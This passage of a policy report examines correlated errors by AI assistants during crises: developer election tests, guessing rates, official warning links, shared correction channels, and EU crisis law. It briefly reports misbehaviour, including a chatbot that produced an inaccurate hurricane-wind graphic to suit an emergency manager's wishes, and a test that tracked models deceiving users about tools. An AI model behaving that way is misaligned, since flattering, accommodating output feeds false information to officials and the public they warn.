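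For now, simulated users are better for generating questions than for predicting reactions. Testers can compare simulated questions with real ones and discard those that look artificial, but they have no similar way to check a prediction that 5% of residents would flee. They could get a better estimate by showing volunteers the answers collected in the test and asking what they believe and what they would do. This estimate would still be limited, because volunteers who know the fire is imaginary are not really afraid.

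### What developers and public bodies publish

OpenAI's replay method is the published developer test most similar to the one described here, but it tracked 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as deceiving users about tools or producing banned sexual content, rather than honest mistakes about the news. Its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. It replays only one reply at a time, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The 4,000 wrong answers about the smoke would fall below that limit. OpenAI says developers still need targeted tests for rare but serious failures.

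Anthropic has published more about elections. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports three kinds of test that are relevant here.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately to 600 harmful and legitimate requests | 100% | 99.8% |
| Responded appropriately in simulated influence operations over several turns | 94% | 90% |
| Searched the web when asked about the US midterms | 92% | 95% |

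The first two tests mainly cover people who try to misuse Claude, whereas a correlated failure can mislead people who ask honest questions. The search test is more relevant, but it measures whether Claude searched, not whether its answer was right. It also doesn't show whether the remaining 5% to 8% of cases were scattered or concentrated on certain questions. If Claude consistently failed to search for certain questions, everyone who asked them could get the same outdated answer. Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions in three versions each, so it could check for this, but it published only the overall rates.

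Anthropic's earlier post *Testing and mitigating elections related risks* describes work with outside experts that included questions about election administration and sometimes compared Claude with other companies' models. So there is precedent for developers testing several assistants on the same questions.

Other companies had published less by June. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that Meta's election statement gave no information about safeguards for its AI models, Microsoft did not appear to have updated its plans, and xAI had no clear election policies. Even the more detailed plans mostly covered reliable sources, misuse, political bias and labels for AI-generated media. Some companies may have published more before the vote.

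Disaster research has tested parts of the problem. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' answers to common health questions after an earthquake in *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses*. English answers from every platform were harder to read than recommended, and modes with more reasoning may have made instructions less concise and harder to act on. A crisis test should therefore also check whether a hurried reader can follow the answer. Wang and colleagues call for tests with ordinary users before anyone relies on these chatbots in an emergency.

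Among public bodies, the Bank of England has gone furthest towards testing for correlated AI behaviour. Breeden (2026) describes this work in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a reply to a parliamentary committee that had called for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank is analysing AI scenarios and working with other countries on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd. It is also working with the UK's AI Security Institute on the risks that advanced agents could pose to financial stability. This work covers financial firms and markets, so it would not show what assistants tell the public during a fire or a war.

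None of these publications describes a test that puts several public assistants through the same unfolding crisis and counts how many users they would mislead together. Companies or governments may have run such tests privately. Publishing the results would let outsiders check the scoring and learn which mistakes the assistants share, but it could also show propagandists which false claims work best. Testers could reduce that risk by publishing the method and total scores immediately and withholding the individual questions until developers have fixed the worst failures.

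## What can limit the damage once a crisis has begun?

Early in a crisis, an assistant does the least harm if it says what isn't yet known and sends people to whoever is issuing warnings. A correction sent to every assistant at once could fix a shared error within minutes, but a false correction sent the same way would mislead all their users. European law will soon apply emergency powers to part of ChatGPT, but those powers are unlikely to help in the first hours of a crisis.

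### Saying "not yet known"

Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the percentage it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the lowest rate in autumn 2026 as 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and one setting of Gemini 4 Carbon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

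A model with a high rate can still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It was therefore wrong on only about 12% of all questions, although these made up more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

Developers can reduce guessing quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time, compared with 92% for its predecessor. The newer Astra guessed 59% of the time, but this is not necessarily a step back, because the firm removed the easiest questions from the test in October. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) took the test's original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models handle breaking news.

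The more harm a mistake would do, the surer an assistant should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer does G units of good and a wrong one L units of harm, both compared with saying "not yet known". Answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above L/(G + L). If wrongly telling a resident that a road is safe does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the assistant should be at least 90% sure. The net score treats G and L as equal, so any guess that is more likely right than wrong raises it on average.

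Declining too often is also a problem, because a more cautious assistant will usually withhold some correct answers. The example assistants below have guessing rates close to the highest and lowest in the tests.

| Answers to 100 residents | Right | Wrong | "Not yet known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that guesses | 70 | 18 | 12 |
| Cautious assistant | 55 | 2 | 43 |

If a fifth of the residents who get no answer go on to believe a rumour they hear elsewhere, the guessing assistant leaves about 20 people misled and the cautious one about 11. If 70% of them do, the cautious assistant leaves more people misled, 32 compared with 26. Caution therefore helps most when residents can get more reliable information elsewhere. The cautious assistant also leaves 15 more residents without correct advice than the guessing one does, and some of them may wait too long to leave.

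Telling a model to be modest may not be enough to reduce false reassurance. In Fadurudeen's weather test, only real alert data reduced it. If an assistant has no air readings for a burning plant, it can at least tell a resident where the readings will be published.

### Links to official warnings

An assistant can link to a page that the responsible office can update without waiting for a change to the model. Many people will already have received an official alert. The Alerting Authority's *Do Alerts Really Work?* discusses a study by the research organisation RAND in which 91% of Americans received a national phone alert. Rural residents were less likely to receive it, and some people, especially younger and lower-income people, had opted out of alerts. An assistant could reach people who opted out, but not those with no signal.

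Officials can also be slow to issue warnings. When fire destroyed Paradise, California, in November 2018, a power company employee reported flames about seven miles from the town at around 6:20 a.m. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center (2026), the fire reached the town at 7:44, but the county did not begin issuing evacuation warnings and orders until 7:57. A resident who followed a link at 7:50 would have found no warning. An assistant should therefore never treat the absence of an order as evidence of safety, and it should mention credible reports of fire even before officials confirm them.

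Some delays and omissions happen because good alerts are hard to write. *Local officials have a powerful tool to warn residents of emergencies* (2025) describes an online tool that FEMA commissioned from researchers at the University at Albany. The tool takes officials through a series of prompts so that they include the details that best reduce delay.

Some officials have turned to chatbots, which can put errors into the official source itself. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes an Alabama emergency manager who asked a chatbot for help in October, when Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast. He wanted people to focus on the risk to his county, and the chatbot produced an inaccurate graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. The disaster expert Laura Myers, who heard about it from a meteorologist, said the chatbot "did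 what he wanted it to do". It seems to have accommodated the official's wishes. Any assistant that cited the graphic would have repeated another chatbot's mistake with the county's authority behind it.

Most emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts Bittle mentions think its use is already widespread. It is attractive because officials often write in jargon and leave out information the public needs. Bittle argues that chatbots could help if people take them seriously, but it is uncertain whether people will.

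The evidence on trust is thin, but it suggests that one policy will not suit everyone. Researchers in Austin, Texas, surveyed residents who speak Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese or Korean about AI-generated emergency messages, then compared engagement with messages written by people and by AI. Texas Connect (2025) reports that trust in AI varied between groups. The team also struggled to recruit participants, which the city attributed to some communities' lower trust in institutions. People who distrust officials may therefore be missing from the results, and a link to an official page is least likely to persuade them. An assistant could instead show them the air readings themselves, or name a hospital or local group that has independently confirmed the warning.

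### A correction that reaches every assistant

An official page corrects only the assistants that retrieve it, while a shared channel would send each correction to all of them at once. X's community notes come closest to such a channel, though they serve only one platform. Grok began citing the note on the fake airport video within about a minute. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) cites research showing that posts with a visible note get fewer reposts and likes, and that earlier notes work better.

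Suppose 100,000 people an hour ask about a claim, and 30% of them would get a wrong answer without the channel. If every assistant repeats the channel's corrections and 2% of those corrections are false, the average number misled falls from 30,000 an hour to 2,000. But each false correction would mislead all 100,000, including 70,000 who would otherwise have had the right answer.

Officials have made mistakes on this scale. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way. At 100,000 questions an hour, assistants would have received about 63,000 questions in that time. Attackers could also target a shared channel, because they would need to break into only one system instead of deceiving several assistants separately. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's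 Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House, and US share prices briefly fell.

Requiring two organisations to approve each correction would make false ones rarer. If each wrongly approves 2% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will approve a false correction about 0.6% of the time. But if the second approval takes 15 minutes, 25,000 people will ask in the meantime and 7,500 will get a wrong answer. A reasonable compromise is to show the first organisation's statement immediately, with its name and the time, and to treat it as settled only once the second agrees. Each correction should also expire unless someone renews it, so that unnoticed mistakes don't stay in circulation.

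Another option is "prebunking", which means showing people common forms of misinformation before a specific rumour appears. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025) recommends this approach. For example, an assistant could mention that old videos often recirculate after an earthquake. This is harder to get wrong because the assistant doesn't have to judge any particular video, but it could add to the doubts chatbots have already raised about real pictures.

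### Variety or one clear message

Variety among assistants and their sources protects against a shared error, but it also exposes people to conflicting advice. The two assistants in the earlier example, each wrong 10% of the time, disagree more often when their errors are less correlated.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | The two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 10.8% |
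| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

If the two assistants' errors are independent, a resident who consults both will get conflicting answers 18% of the time. In half of those cases, the first answer is right and the second gives her a reason to doubt it. Any delay is harmless if she is deciding whether to share a video, but could be fatal if she is deciding whether to leave.

How far assistants should rely on the same official source depends on the kind of fact. The responsible office or the law sets evacuation zones, road closures and voting deadlines, so assistants lose nothing by all relying on the same official record for these, provided it is current. But an office can be wrong about whether smoke is poisonous or how many people have died, so independent evidence is valuable for those questions, and local sources may be better informed than a general summary of opinion.

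### What companies have said they do

Companies have described their election policies in more detail than their plans for other emergencies. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI had ChatGPT send people who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, and reported about a million such answers in the final month. On election day and the day after, ChatGPT gave about two million answers telling people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. Google restricted Gemini more tightly that year, so Gemini declined many election questions and suggested Google Search instead. This prevented some errors but also withheld simple facts.

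In July 2024, when President Biden left the race, X's AI assistant, Grok, wrongly told users that the deadline for changing ballots had passed in nine states. X took more than a week to correct the answer. After the chief election officials of five of those states complained, X changed Grok to direct people with election questions to Vote.gov.

McQue reported that assistants still made errors in October 2026 tests, despite these measures. A link under a wrong deadline helps only people who click it, so an assistant would do better to answer questions about deadlines by quoting the date from the official page or giving only the link.

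For other emergencies, Google's practice of turning off AI summaries for some breaking news is the clearest example of a company choosing to say less. Users lose less than they would with a refusal because they still get links.

### What European law can require

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had done so for an AI chatbot. ChatGPT's extra duties begin in January 2027.

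Article 36 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Crisis response mechanism* reproduces, defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A board of national regulators must first recommend action. The Commission can then require a designated company to do three things:

1. Assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat.
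2. Take proportionate measures to prevent or limit that contribution.
3. Report on what it did and how well it worked.

The company chooses the measures. For an assistant, these might include searching the web before answering any question about the crisis, or showing official notices. The requirements can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. A disputed election would count as a crisis only if it seriously threatened public security. Because the board has to act first and the company then gets time to comply, Article 36 is better suited to an epidemic than to the first evening of a fire.

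Its coverage of assistants is incomplete.

| Service | Does Article 36 apply? |
|---|---|
| AI summaries in Google Search, Grok's replies on X | Probably, as parts of services already designated |
| ChatGPT's search function | From January 2027 |
| ChatGPT's answers without a search | Unclear |
| Assistants that are neither designated nor part of a designated service | No |

The third row matters because ChatGPT does not always search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the chat function does not count, the law might not cover failures like ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture.

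Outside emergencies, the DSA requires designated services to assess and reduce risks to elections, public security and public health. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that it also lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study these risks. Researchers could use this data to find out how often an error reached many users at once, which has so far been hidden because conversations are private.

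The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply whether or not the product built on the model searches the web. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a threshold that the largest models exceed. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

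The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, public security or society that can spread at scale, so it could cover a correlated failure. But the code of practice that many developers follow focuses mainly on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An unintentional error about smoke fits none of these well, although developers are also supposed to look for other risks. The Act has no equivalent of Article 36, so it is more useful for making companies prepare for a crisis than for directing their response.

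### Should governments direct the answers?

Giving governments power over AI assistants' answers during a crisis could let them suppress criticism when it matters most. In April 2022, 38 organisations objected to draft crisis rules in the EU's Digital Services Act that would have let the European Commission declare an emergency by itself, with no time limit. The free-speech group Article 19 argued in *EU* that decisions affecting free expression cannot legitimately rest on executive power alone. The danger is greater with an assistant than with a search page, because a user who sees one answer may never learn that there was another view. Officials can also be mistaken, as they were when they advised against wearing masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

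Lawmakers partly addressed this objection. The final text requires the board's recommendation, a time limit and publication of each decision, and leaves the choice of measures to the company. But the board consists of regulators, so the executive still makes the decision, and the Commission reports to the European Parliament only afterwards. DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* adds that the definition of a crisis remains broad, and that the related rules on voluntary crisis protocols don't specify who decides which information is reliable.

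Supporters of such powers can reply that assistants are already not neutral, because a few companies privately decide which sources an assistant relies on and when it declines to answer. A published decision that courts can review is easier to challenge than an unannounced change to a model. Requiring an assistant to show a clearly labelled official warning also restricts speech much less than dictating its answer, since the assistant can still report that scientists or opposition parties disagree.

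That reply is convincing for evacuation orders but much less so for a disputed election, where the government may be a party to the dispute. A notice about the count should come from the election office or a court, and assistants should still be free to report challenges to it. Outsiders also need a way to object quickly. ISD's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022) proposes a rapid channel for civil society groups to tell platforms about wrongly removed content. A similar channel for assistants could handle complaints about false official notices and about accurate answers that a company had suppressed.
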